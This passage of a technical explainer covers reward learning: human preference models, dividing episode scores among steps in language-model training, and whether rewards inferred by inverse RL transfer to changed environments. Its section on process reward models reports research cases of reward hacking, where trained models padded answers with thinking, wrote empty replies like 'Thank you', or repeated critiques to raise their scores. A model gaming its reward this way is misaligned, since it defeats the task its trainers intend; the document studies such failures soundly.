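One solution is to let fragments continue after the episode ends, with a known reward of 0 for each step in a terminal state. A two-step fragment can then consist of a bridge crossing and a step spent at Goal. Without discounting, adding c to the reward for each of the cart's actual moves raises the sum for this fragment by c and the sum for the road by 2c, so comparisons can detect the change. Another solution is to give every episode the same length, so that the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

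Comparisons don't determine a unique reward for each step, so some methods favour simple rewards. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* discourages rewards that are large or vary a lot over time. This selects a single reward for each step, but the true reward may be neither small nor smooth.

Comparisons of one-step fragments don't reveal the discount factor either. The cart's single steps have the same rewards for any γ, but the bridge becomes the better choice when γ is below 5/6. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows γ. Their result for fragments also relies on comparing fragments of different lengths, and they leave open what happens if fragments have a minimum or maximum length.

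### Do people add up rewards?

All these results assume that people judge a fragment by its rewards alone. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step, and it moves towards the goal in one two-step fragment and away from it in another. The rewards sum to −2 in both fragments, but most people would probably prefer the one where the agent gets closer to the goal.

To account for this, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge fragments by regret and tend to prefer the one with less. The regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), the negative of the optimal advantage, and the regret of a fragment is the sum over its steps. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also consider the change in expected return, which is the sum of the rewards plus the value of the last state minus the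 value of the first. The table applies the three models to the cart's single steps, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Reward | Change in expected return | Minus regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe crossing | 10 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Failed crossing | −20 | −24.4 | −0.4 |
| Dock to Road | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Road to Goal | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is the original reward after shaping with the optimal values. The last column averages this shaped reward over the possible next states, which removes the effect of luck. Someone who judges by regret therefore prefers setting off by road even to a safe crossing, and is indifferent between a safe crossing and the ditch. In a deterministic environment, the last two columns would be the same.

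Regret's theoretical advantage is that unlimited comparisons always identify the optimal policies, even if people make no mistakes and all fragments have the same length. The top-ranked fragments are those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions. Any other reward that produces the same ranking must also give those fragments zero regret, so it has the same optimal actions. But the comparisons don't identify the reward itself, because they never show that the ditch is worse than a safe crossing.

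To test the models, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and most moves subtracted 1 or 2. The final data set contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was about 54% for summed reward and 57% for regret.

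Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people's choices still depended on how much each fragment improved the agent's position, which is harder to explain with the summed-reward model. When a program learned rewards from about 18 to 90 preferences, assuming that people choose by regret produced near-optimal behaviour more often than assuming they choose by summed reward. With about 180 or more preferences, both assumptions always produced near-optimal behaviour. The study used one deterministic game, so it couldn't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes.

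### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, a program that assumes summed reward will learn optimal advantages and call them rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that both models add up one number per step and put the difference between the sums into the same formula. The program will find the numbers that people actually added up, whichever model it assumes.

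With perfect learning, this mistake doesn't change the best policy. The advantages are the average rewards after shaping with the optimal values, and the highest advantage in every state is 0. For the cart, the learned rewards would be −0.4 for the bridge and 0 for everything else.

In practice, the undetectable constant can shift the highest advantage away from 0. An agent that maximises the sum of the shifted advantages will never finish the task if it can travel in a loop with a positive total, and will always try to finish if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised the sum of the learned advantages with agents that chose the action with the highest advantage at each step. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and their prediction about loops explained 73 of those differences. They conclude that treating advantages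 as rewards usually does little harm, which may be why the standard method works well, but warn that it often creates an arbitrary bias for or against ending an episode.

Chatbot training often avoids this problem because it treats a whole response as one action and ignores what follows. The chatbot is trained to give the response with the highest learned score, so it doesn't matter whether that score is a reward or an advantage. Knox and colleagues argue that treating the score as an advantage makes more sense for conversations with several turns, because it explains why training can ignore later turns.

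*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a similar mistake can be disastrous. In the paper's model, people judge a fragment by its rewards plus the value of its last state, but the program fits a state reward and assumes that people count only rewards. If people compare single steps from the same state, their choices depend only on the values of the next states. The program therefore learns each state's value, plus a constant, as that state's reward.

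Suppose an agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0 and has a 0.1 chance per step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone has a reward of −1, but from there the agent can either stay or move to a goal with a reward of 20, which sends it back to the ordinary state. The best policy repeats this cycle and earns about 1.6 per step. Relative to the ordinary state, the stepping stone has a value of 15.8 and the goal has a value of 18.4. If these values become the rewards, staying on the stepping stone earns 15.8 per step, while the cycle earns only about 2.9. The agent therefore stays there and averages −1 per step under the original rewards, the worst possible result.

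An optimal advantage doesn't have this effect, because it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. An agent that stays on the stepping stone would gain and lose the same value at each step. The subtracted value is the same for any two steps from the same state, so comparing those steps can't reveal the subtraction, and a program that fits a state reward leaves it out.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest learning a reward function together with a value function that represents what people believe will happen next. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right may prefer a move to the left because they mistakenly believe that leaving the grid on one side brings the robot back on the other. An algorithm based on regret and the true layout would infer that the person wanted the robot to go left. Learning both functions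 makes it possible to attribute the choice to the person's mistaken belief instead. They also prove that this approach recovers a suitable reward if people judge trajectories only by adding up rewards.

### The case for summed reward

The summed-reward model is still attractive because it is simple. The regret model requires estimating the optimal values again whenever the candidate reward changes, and it assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people take future rewards into account but need to know less about the dynamics than the regret model assumes.

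Another option is to change how people judge fragments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people either the summed reward or the regret of each fragment, and each group's choices moved towards the preference model based on the quantity it saw. Training people to calculate one of these quantities had the same effect, although there were only ten people in each group. But programs based on the summed-reward model learned worse rewards from people trained to follow that model than from those who were untrained. The researchers attribute this to the model's identifiability problems, which remain even when people follow it closely.

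A simpler change was to reword the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly but significantly towards summed reward, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well regret fitted people's choices. In a version with random outcomes, neither new question significantly moved choices towards the model it was meant to favour. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so small effects would be hard to detect.

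People may already judge trajectories more by regret than by summed reward. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to add up rewards in one game and then tested them in another. Their choices fitted summed reward less well than untrained people's choices fitted regret. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since judgements based on summed reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those based on regret show that buying a ticket was a bad decision. For the cart, judgements of outcomes would show how bad the ditch is, and judgements of decisions would show that the road is the better choice.

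Comparing complete trajectories avoids much of the disagreement between summed reward and regret. If the environment is deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and end in terminal states, the two predict the same choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore compares complete trajectories instead of fragments. But a preference between two long episodes gives little information about which steps made one better than the other.

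## How can one score for a whole episode be divided among its steps?

A language model that writes a thousand-token answer often gets a single grade at the end, and the training algorithm has to work out how much each token contributed to it. There are infinitely many ways to divide the grade among the tokens. If the parts always add up to the grade, the division doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly change how quickly an algorithm finds that policy.

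Two reward functions are return-equivalent if they give the same total reward on every complete trajectory. Without discounting, a policy has the same expected return under both, because switching between them changes neither the probability of a trajectory nor its return.

For the cart with γ = 1, the road's total reward is −1 + 6 = 5. The owner could keep the same total by giving a reward of 5 on arrival at Goal, 5 on setting out, or 100 on setting out and −95 at Goal. With γ = 0.9, these three schemes are worth 4.5, 5 and 14.5 at Dock, so with discounting the discounted totals have to match instead. Most work on language models doesn't discount, and γ is 1 below unless stated otherwise.

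### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) builds a learning method on return equivalence to deal with delayed rewards. If a reward comes long after the action that caused it, an algorithm like Q-learning needs many updates to carry the information back one step at a time. An algorithm that averages whole returns has to average over everything else that happened in between. The method is designed to give each reward as soon as it becomes predictable.

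Let q(s,a) be the action value when all reward comes at the end. Under the ideal redistribution, the average payment for step t is

q(s_t,a_t) − q(s_{t−1},a_{t−1})

and the first step gets q(s_0,a_0). If the cart's owner pays only at the end of a trip, setting out by road has a value of 5. The redistributed reward pays this 5 immediately and nothing for the last leg, because by then the outcome is certain. Choosing the bridge pays 4, followed by a correction of 6 for a safe crossing or −24 for a fall into the ditch. The corrections average 0, so the agent can compare actions by their immediate payments alone.

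Because q isn't known in advance, RUDDER trains an LSTM (a neural network with memory) to predict the final return after every step. Each step's reward is the change in the prediction, starting from 0. A final correction adds the remaining error, so the total equals the actual return even if the predictions are bad. If the predictions for an episode with a return of 10 are 2, 2, 7 and 9, the steps get 2, 0, 5 and 2, and the correction is 1.

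The network can still fail to identify which steps mattered. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door. The last state shows that the agent has the key, so the network can predict success from that state without learning that picking up the key mattered. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore feed the network the differences between consecutive states. The key then appears only at the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to keep it in memory to predict success.

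They prove that redistribution doesn't change which policies are optimal, even if the network divides the return badly. This doesn't guarantee that an agent will find an optimal policy, and they warn that learning can settle on one that isn't.

In one test of RUDDER, the agent had to accept a loss of 50 at its second step to earn 150 at the end of the episode. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to learn this. The fastest potential-based method needed about 35,900, and ordinary potential shaping needed at least 170,000. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, the potential-based methods are slow because they keep the original delayed reward and only add to it.

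In tests on 52 Atari video games, adding RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, raised the final score in 29 games and lowered it in 23. In Bowling, where the reward comes long after the throw, the score rose from 56 to 192. In Hero it fell from about 32,400 to 15,100, and the researchers attributed this to spurious rewards from the network.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler successors to RUDDER. Some fit a reward for each state and action so that the sum over the episode is as close as possible to the return. Without a final corrective reward like RUDDER's, any error in the fit leaves the sum different from the return.

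### Why text is a special case

When a language model writes, each action adds one token to the prompt and the text so far, so the dynamics are deterministic. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this setup the token-level MDP in *From r to Q*.

The cart can reach Goal by two routes, but only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given text, so the states in text generation form a tree whose branches never rejoin. A reward that depends on everything written so far is therefore an ordinary action reward. RUDDER's redistributed rewards, by contrast, usually break the Markov property because they depend on the previous step.

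The tree also gives a short proof that any two action rewards with equal totals differ by potential shaping. Let r and r' have the same total for every complete answer to a prompt. For each text s, add up the differences r' − r over the tokens written so far, and call the sum Φ(s). Only one path leads to s, so this sum is well defined. Writing one more token a adds one more difference:

Φ(s') = Φ(s) + r'(s,a) − r(s,a)

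Rearranging gives

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s)

which is potential shaping with γ = 1. The potential is 0 at the prompt, where there is nothing to add up, and 0 at the end of every answer, because the totals are equal. Conversely, any potential that is 0 at both ends leaves the totals unchanged. With discounting, the same proof works for equal discounted totals if we divide the accumulated discounted difference at step t by γ^t.

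For example, suppose a model writes two tokens, each x or y, and scores 1 for "xx" and 0 otherwise. One reward function gives the whole score at the end. Another gives 0.5 if the first token is x, then 0.5 if the second is x or −0.5 if it is y. If the first token is y, the second function gives 0 at both steps.

| Answer | Paid at the end | Reward-to-go at second token | Paid in parts | Reward-to-go at second token |
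|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.5 |
| xy | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0.5, then −0.5 | −0.5 |
| yx or yy | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

The total rewards are the same, and the potential is 0.5 for the text "x" and 0 for every other text. If the model is equally likely to choose "x" or "y" for each token, the value of having written "x" is also 0.5, so the potential acts as an ideal baseline for the second token. When one parameter controls that token, as in the policy-gradient example with the cart, giving the whole reward at the end contributes 0.5 to the gradient estimate after "xx" and 0 after "xy". Splitting the reward between the steps contributes 0.25 in both cases, which is the correct average with no noise.

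A division can preserve every episode's total and still be unhelpful. We could also give a reward of −10 for a first x, then +11 for a second x or +10 for a y. An algorithm that looked only one step ahead would then avoid the first x, even though no episode can score without it.

### Reading token rewards from a trained model

Language models trained on human preferences may already contain a way to divide an episode's score among its steps. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training algorithm gives the learned reward model's score on the last token and penalises the language model for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones.

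Rafailov and colleagues show that if π* is the best policy under a penalty of strength β, and π_ref is the reference model, then

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s)

where V* is the optimal value with the penalty included. The right-hand side is the original reward after shaping with V*. The left-hand side needs only the probabilities that the two models give to a token, so anyone with both models can calculate a reward for every token.

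The potential V* is 0 at the end of an answer but not at the prompt, so every answer's total falls by V*(prompt). With β = 1 and a reference model that tosses a fair coin for each token, the two-token task has these rewards:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| xy | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| yx or yy | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

The best answer still scores exactly 1 more than each of the others. The shift of 0.36 cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, but it can distort a comparison between answers to different prompts.

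The division also depends on the reference model. If that model almost always wrote a second x after a first one, the second x would receive almost no reward. A token's reward therefore measures how much it improved the prospects of a high score, given what the reference model was likely to write next.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a DPO-trained model divides credit sensibly by putting two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The model's rewards changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. They call this evidence qualitative. They also searched for answers with a high total probability, which should amount to searching for a high reward. Keeping five candidate texts at each step raised the model's win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more made the answers very long and lowered the win rate.

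Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is optimal for some token reward, so the equation can't show that this reward is what people wanted. The training comparisons constrain only the sums over whole answers, and only for the answers people saw. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with a modified version that ranked held-out pairs only slightly better (73.6% against 72.2%), but in the example it shows, the modified version gave much more weight to the tokens that mattered. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards at the end of training only partly overlapped with those earlier in training.

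The totals can be unreliable too. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards read from a language model's probabilities with rewards from a model that has a separate output for the score. With the same data and underlying language model, the rewards read from probabilities depended more on superficial features of wording and often generalised worse.

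### Step rewards that keep the total

The same idea works for larger steps, such as a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. A natural potential is the chance of eventual success. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how, in a mathematical proof, this potential would rise with each correct step and collapse at the first error. But nobody knows the true chance of success, so a practical method needs a substitute.

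Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, score individual steps by asking the model for its current plan. They trained a model to settle everyday arrangements in conversation. In one scenario, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch, and the right plan depends on whether she can attend, which only she knows. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact like this, and no plan is right in both.

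After every turn, a program asks the model which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. The reply isn't added to the conversation. The potential is 0.25 if the plan fits its own version. It is 0.1 higher if the private fact is available in both conversations and the plan from the other version wouldn't fit. The potential is 0 at the start and the end.

Suppose Leo has the wrong plan until Maya says she can attend, and then switches to the right one. The turn in which he switches earns 0.35. If the conversation ends with a full score of 1, the last turn gets the remaining 0.65. If Leo instead ruins the arrangement and scores 0, the last turn gets −0.35.

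The trained model succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks, up from 20.4% before training. PPO with the whole score given at the end of each episode reached 25.0%, and GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, reached 26.3%. PPO is the fairest comparison because it used the same scenarios and final reward. The trained model succeeded on eight more tasks than PPO, a difference that could be due to chance.

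A shaping formula alone doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for using a tool if the model is more likely to answer correctly afterwards. Its training algorithm then rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so the paper treats the shaping theorem as support for the design, not a guarantee.

Another problem arises when a step's reward depends on later steps. *SCAR* (2025) divides a reward model's score using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that gives each part its average contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. In "xx", each x gets 0.5. In "xy", both tokens get 0, because the reward model gives 0 to the whole text and to each of its parts. The first x therefore gets 0.5 or 0 depending on the token after it, so this isn't an action reward and the shaping proof doesn't cover it.

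The totals and expected returns are still right. But an algorithm that credits the second token only with its reward-to-go leaves out the first token's reward, even though the second token helped to determine it. The algorithm therefore computes a difference of 0.5 between x and y, when the true difference is 1.

Dividing the score equally among the tokens can make the algorithm favour a worse answer. Suppose a model has written one token and can either finish with one more, for a score of 1, or write three more, for a score of 0.8. Each token gets 0.5 in the short answer and 0.2 in the long one, so the reward-to-go from the second token is 0.5 in the short answer and 0.6 in the long one. The algorithm would therefore favour the long answer, despite its lower score. Weighting every token by the full score avoids this mistake but adds noise.

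### Step rewards that change the objective

Some methods use the shaping formula but don't set the potential to 0 at the end. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate the probability that each reasoning step is correct, given that all earlier steps were. Each step's reward is the logarithm of that probability. If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69. The total, about −0.90, is the logarithm of 0.405, the estimated probability that the whole answer is correct.

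This divides an estimate of the outcome exactly among the steps, but the policy with the highest average total isn't always the one that is right most often. A policy whose answers all have a 20% chance of being correct has an average total of −1.61. If half of a policy's answers are certain to be correct and the other half have a 1% chance, its average total is lower, at −2.30, although it is right more than twice as often.

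Zhang and colleagues tested the totals by using them to choose the best of 32 answers to each problem in the mathematics set MATH500. With one small language model, the chosen answers were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary step-scoring model and 45.2% for majority voting. This test depends only on the totals, so it does not measure whether the division among steps was useful.

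A process reward model, which scores each step of an answer, changes the objective more directly if the algorithm adds up the scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that performance collapsed at training step 25 when they did this. By training step 80, the average benchmark score was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. The reward model gave high scores to steps where the language model thought about the problem and low scores to faulty attempts at a solution, so the language model could raise its total score by thinking without ever solving anything.

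Cheng and colleagues instead judge an answer by its worst step. Three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have a higher sum than three that score 0.5, but a worse minimum. To use this objective with ordinary software, they replace each score r_i with

r_i × e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score and every other step gets 0. They used T = 0.1.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model trained for mathematics. AMC23 is one of the five benchmarks.

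| Training signal | All five benchmarks | AMC23 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Worst step | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Worst step, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the worst-step method, but the method's five scores average 48.3, the same as for training on checked answers. Almost all of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23. The stronger results are that the worst-step method matched training on checked answers without needing checked answers, and that methods using step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps.

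The formula can reward a weaker step more than a better one, because whether a step is the worst can depend on later steps. Suppose the first step scores 0.8 and T is close to 0. A second step that scores 0.7 is the worst, so it gets 0.7, while a better one that scores 0.9 gets 0. Reward-to-go is then higher for the weaker step. The problem doesn't arise if bad steps have negative scores, as in the example Cheng and colleagues show. A safer division would give the first step its score and each later step the change in the lowest score so far, which here is −0.1 for the weaker step and 0 for the better one. These rewards add up to the worst score, and each depends only on the text so far.

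No way of dividing the episode's score can correct a step score that is wrong. At about training step 270, the model trained only on worst-step scores began to write empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Thank you." The scoring model rated these highly because it scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that learned to write critiques. The model kept repeating the same critique, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

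Cheng and colleagues kept training stable in their main experiment by checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems. But when they doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, training collapsed within five steps of the first long, repetitive answers that the checker marked correct.

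## Does a reward learned from behaviour still work when the environment changes?

A reward can explain someone's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still lead to bad choices in another. It is more likely to keep working if the true reward depends only on the state, or if the observer has watched behaviour under several dynamics or discount factors.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, such as how experts drive or how workers choose between job offers. Copying the policy is enough to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but a reward may also predict what the same people would do in a different one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change how they make decisions when the government changes its policy. A model fitted to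 their old decisions therefore can't be trusted to predict the effect of the change.

### What behaviour reveals

Suppose an observer knows the cart's dynamics and discount factor and can watch the cart for as long as necessary. If the cart never makes mistakes, it always takes the road. This shows that the road is better than the bridge, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy reveals the reward only up to changes that preserve the optimal actions. They assume that the policy takes every optimal action some of the time. Without this assumption, even a reward of 0 everywhere would fit the cart's behaviour.

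An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that always acts optimally. One common model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's optimal advantage. Another assumes that the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. With β = 1, both models predict that the cart will take the road about 60% of the time, and an observer who knows β can calculate the difference of 0.4 from this figure. Skalse and colleagues show that under either model, the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

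For the second model, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every action reward that fits. If λ = 1/β is the weight on the bonus, then for any function v of states, the reward

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) v(s')

produces exactly the observed policy, with v as its value function. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value for each state.

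Economists have long used the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their version, the agent always takes the best action, but each action comes with a random bonus that only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, the two models have the same policy and the same trajectories. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent likes variety or has private reasons for its choices.

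### Two changes that break a learned reward

Suppose workers repair the bridge so that it holds 95% of the time instead of 80%. Under the true rewards, crossing is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, and the cart should take the bridge. An observer who had stored the old average of 4 as an action reward would still use that value and send the cart by road.

Learning a transition reward from the old behaviour doesn't help. As before, an observer who knows that the bridge was worth 4 can say only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 4, where x is the reward for a safe crossing and y the reward for a failed one. Since y = 20 − 4x, the repaired bridge is worth

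0.95x + 0.05(20 − 4x) = 0.75x + 1

which can be any number at all. The true rewards of 10 and −20 give 8.5, but rewards of −8 and 52 give −5, and they fit the old behaviour equally well.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for any two environments. If we choose any number for each action whose next-state probabilities differ between the two, some transition reward fits the old action values exactly and has the chosen numbers as its averages in the new environment. As with the bridge, the old and new probabilities give two independent equations for the rewards of each such action, which always have a solution. The result covers all data that can be calculated from action values, including the behaviour of optimal and noisily optimal agents.

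However, the theorem allows rewards of any size. Suppose the observer knows that every reward is between −20 and 20. Then x must be between 0 and 10, so the repaired bridge is worth between 1 and 8.5, and the best route is still uncertain. But if the repair had raised the success rate only to 81%, the bridge would be worth between 3.8 and 4.3, and the road would certainly be better. Small changes are therefore less dangerous if the observer can rule out extreme rewards.

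Shaping causes a different failure. An observer who sees only the cart's noisy choices could infer that the advantages are the reward, with −0.4 for the bridge and 0 for both steps of the road. If a landslide then closes the last stretch of the road, a cart that goes that way gets stuck at Road. Under the true reward, the road is now worth −1 and the bridge 4. Under the learned reward, the road is worth 0 and the bridge −0.4, so the cart would take the road and get stuck.

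*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly travels from a start state to A or B and back. It gets 1 each time it returns from A and −1 each time it returns from B. Shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, to the actions that lead to A and B, without changing the best policy. But if the two actions then swap destinations, an agent that optimises the shaped reward will keep visiting B for ever, getting −1 under the original reward each time it returns.

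The problem here is that a shaped reward was stored as an action reward. If the 1 had been attached to the transition from the start to A, it would have stayed with A after the swap, because shaping a transition reward is safe under any dynamics. The landslide is harder to handle because it makes staying at Road possible, a move nobody has seen. If Road has a potential of 6, shaping requires a reward of 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6 for each step spent there, but that number can't be learned from the old behaviour.

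### The case for state rewards

Fu and colleagues propose learning a state reward, which leaves much less room for shaping. Suppose the true reward r(s) is a state reward and the observer finds another state reward r'(s) that produces the same noisy policy. The two can differ only by shaping with some potential f, so if the dynamics are deterministic,

r'(s) − r(s) = γf(s') − f(s)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so every state that the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same f. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere, and r' equals r plus a constant. The learned reward then has the same optimal policies as the true one under any dynamics, at least in a process that never ends.

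A second theorem in the paper is a converse, that any reward which works under all dynamics must be a state reward. This is true of action rewards but not of transition rewards, because adding shaping to a state reward produces a transition reward that depends on the next state and still has the right optimal policies under any dynamics.

The method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), is a form of adversarial imitation learning in which the discriminator's estimate that a step came from the expert has the form

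D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

When the agent matches the expert, the discriminator can do no better than D = 1/2, so f must equal log π(a|s), which is the expert's advantage. If f were not split into g and h, the method would therefore use this advantage as its learned reward. The split lets h absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with linked states, g becomes the true state reward and h the value function, each up to a constant.

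They first tested this on random MDPs with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. The version that learned a state reward recovered the true reward, while the version that learned an action reward recovered a shaped advantage. When they drew new transition probabilities, the state reward led to an optimal policy, but the action reward led to a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

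In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go left around a wall during training and right during testing. Only the agent with AIRL's state reward reached the goal consistently. The action rewards encouraged the old path, which the new wall blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to find a new way of moving. The table shows the average score over five runs.

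| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the expert | −58.8 |
| Action reward from an older method | −44.8 |
| State reward from the older method | −43.4 |
| State reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's state reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the alternatives didn't move it forward at all. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer when a copied policy can't, although the ant scored less than half of what it achieved with the true reward. Using a state reward isn't enough by itself, because the one learned by the older method failed to transfer. That method, which evaluated whole trajectories at once, had learned poorly even in the original task.

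### Where state rewards fall short

The argument for state rewards requires the true reward to be a state reward, which rules out any penalty that depends on the action. If running the cart's lamp on the bridge reduces the reward by 1, a noisy cart with β = 1 will leave the lamp off about 2.7 times as often as it turns it on. No state reward can produce this difference, because the lamp doesn't affect where the cart ends up.

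An observer can at least detect this mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that a state reward fits a noisy policy only if some value function v satisfies

λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ Σ_{s'} [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v(s')

for every state and every pair of actions a and b. For the lamp, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side isn't. If no exact solution exists, they suggest choosing the v that comes closest, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible in a certain sense.

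Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. When Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in the environments it had trained in, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah scored 891.9 with a state reward and 1,839.8 with an action reward. On a swimming task the scores were close, at 136.4 with a state reward and 139.1 with an action reward.

Cao and colleagues also found that the linking condition is imprecise and, on some readings, insufficient. If the agent has only one action, every state may be linked to every other, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. This is because random outcomes constrain only averages of f. The linking condition is enough for deterministic dynamics, and they prove that it is enough for random ones if each state also has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has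 possible next states.

The cart doesn't meet this requirement, because it has two actions at Dock and three possible next states. Suppose the true rewards on arrival are −4.6 for Road, 10 for Goal and −20 for Ditch, which make the road worth 4.4 and the bridge 4, as before. Rewards of 4.4, 0 and 20 give the same two values, so they produce the same behaviour. With this second set, the bridge is worth only 1 after the repair, so the cart would still take the road. If Dock had also had a second bridge that held 95% of the time, the cart's preference between the bridges would have revealed that Goal was 30 better than Ditch.

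Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing the linking condition with one that is easier to satisfy. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the optimal policy, n the number of states and I the identity matrix. They argue that as γ approaches 1, a state reward transfers if P − I has rank n − 1. They use random matrix theory to show that a large random transition matrix almost certainly meets this condition. One singular value of P − I is 0, and the others are close to 1, differing from it by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to small factors. In their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, the singular values followed this pattern.

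From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor transfer is due to the learning algorithms that researchers use with AIRL, not to AIRL itself. But their rank condition can't be sufficient. Suppose the agent has two actions, and they have identical effects in every state of the old environment. P can still have the required rank, yet the agent is indifferent between the actions whatever its state reward, so its behaviour reveals nothing about that reward. If the actions have different effects in a new environment, an agent that optimises a wrong reward will choose badly. The condition fails here because it averages over the agent's actions, while the information about the reward comes from the differences between them.

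### Watching more than one environment

Watching the same agent, or agents with the same reward, in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first arises because multiplying a state reward by a positive number or adding a constant never changes behaviour in their endless environments, so they treat the results as the same reward written differently. The second arises only because behaviour in one environment reveals too little about the reward, and experiments in more environments can remove it.

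They first consider an experimenter who can choose any dynamics, and an agent that never makes mistakes. The experiments are in two stages:

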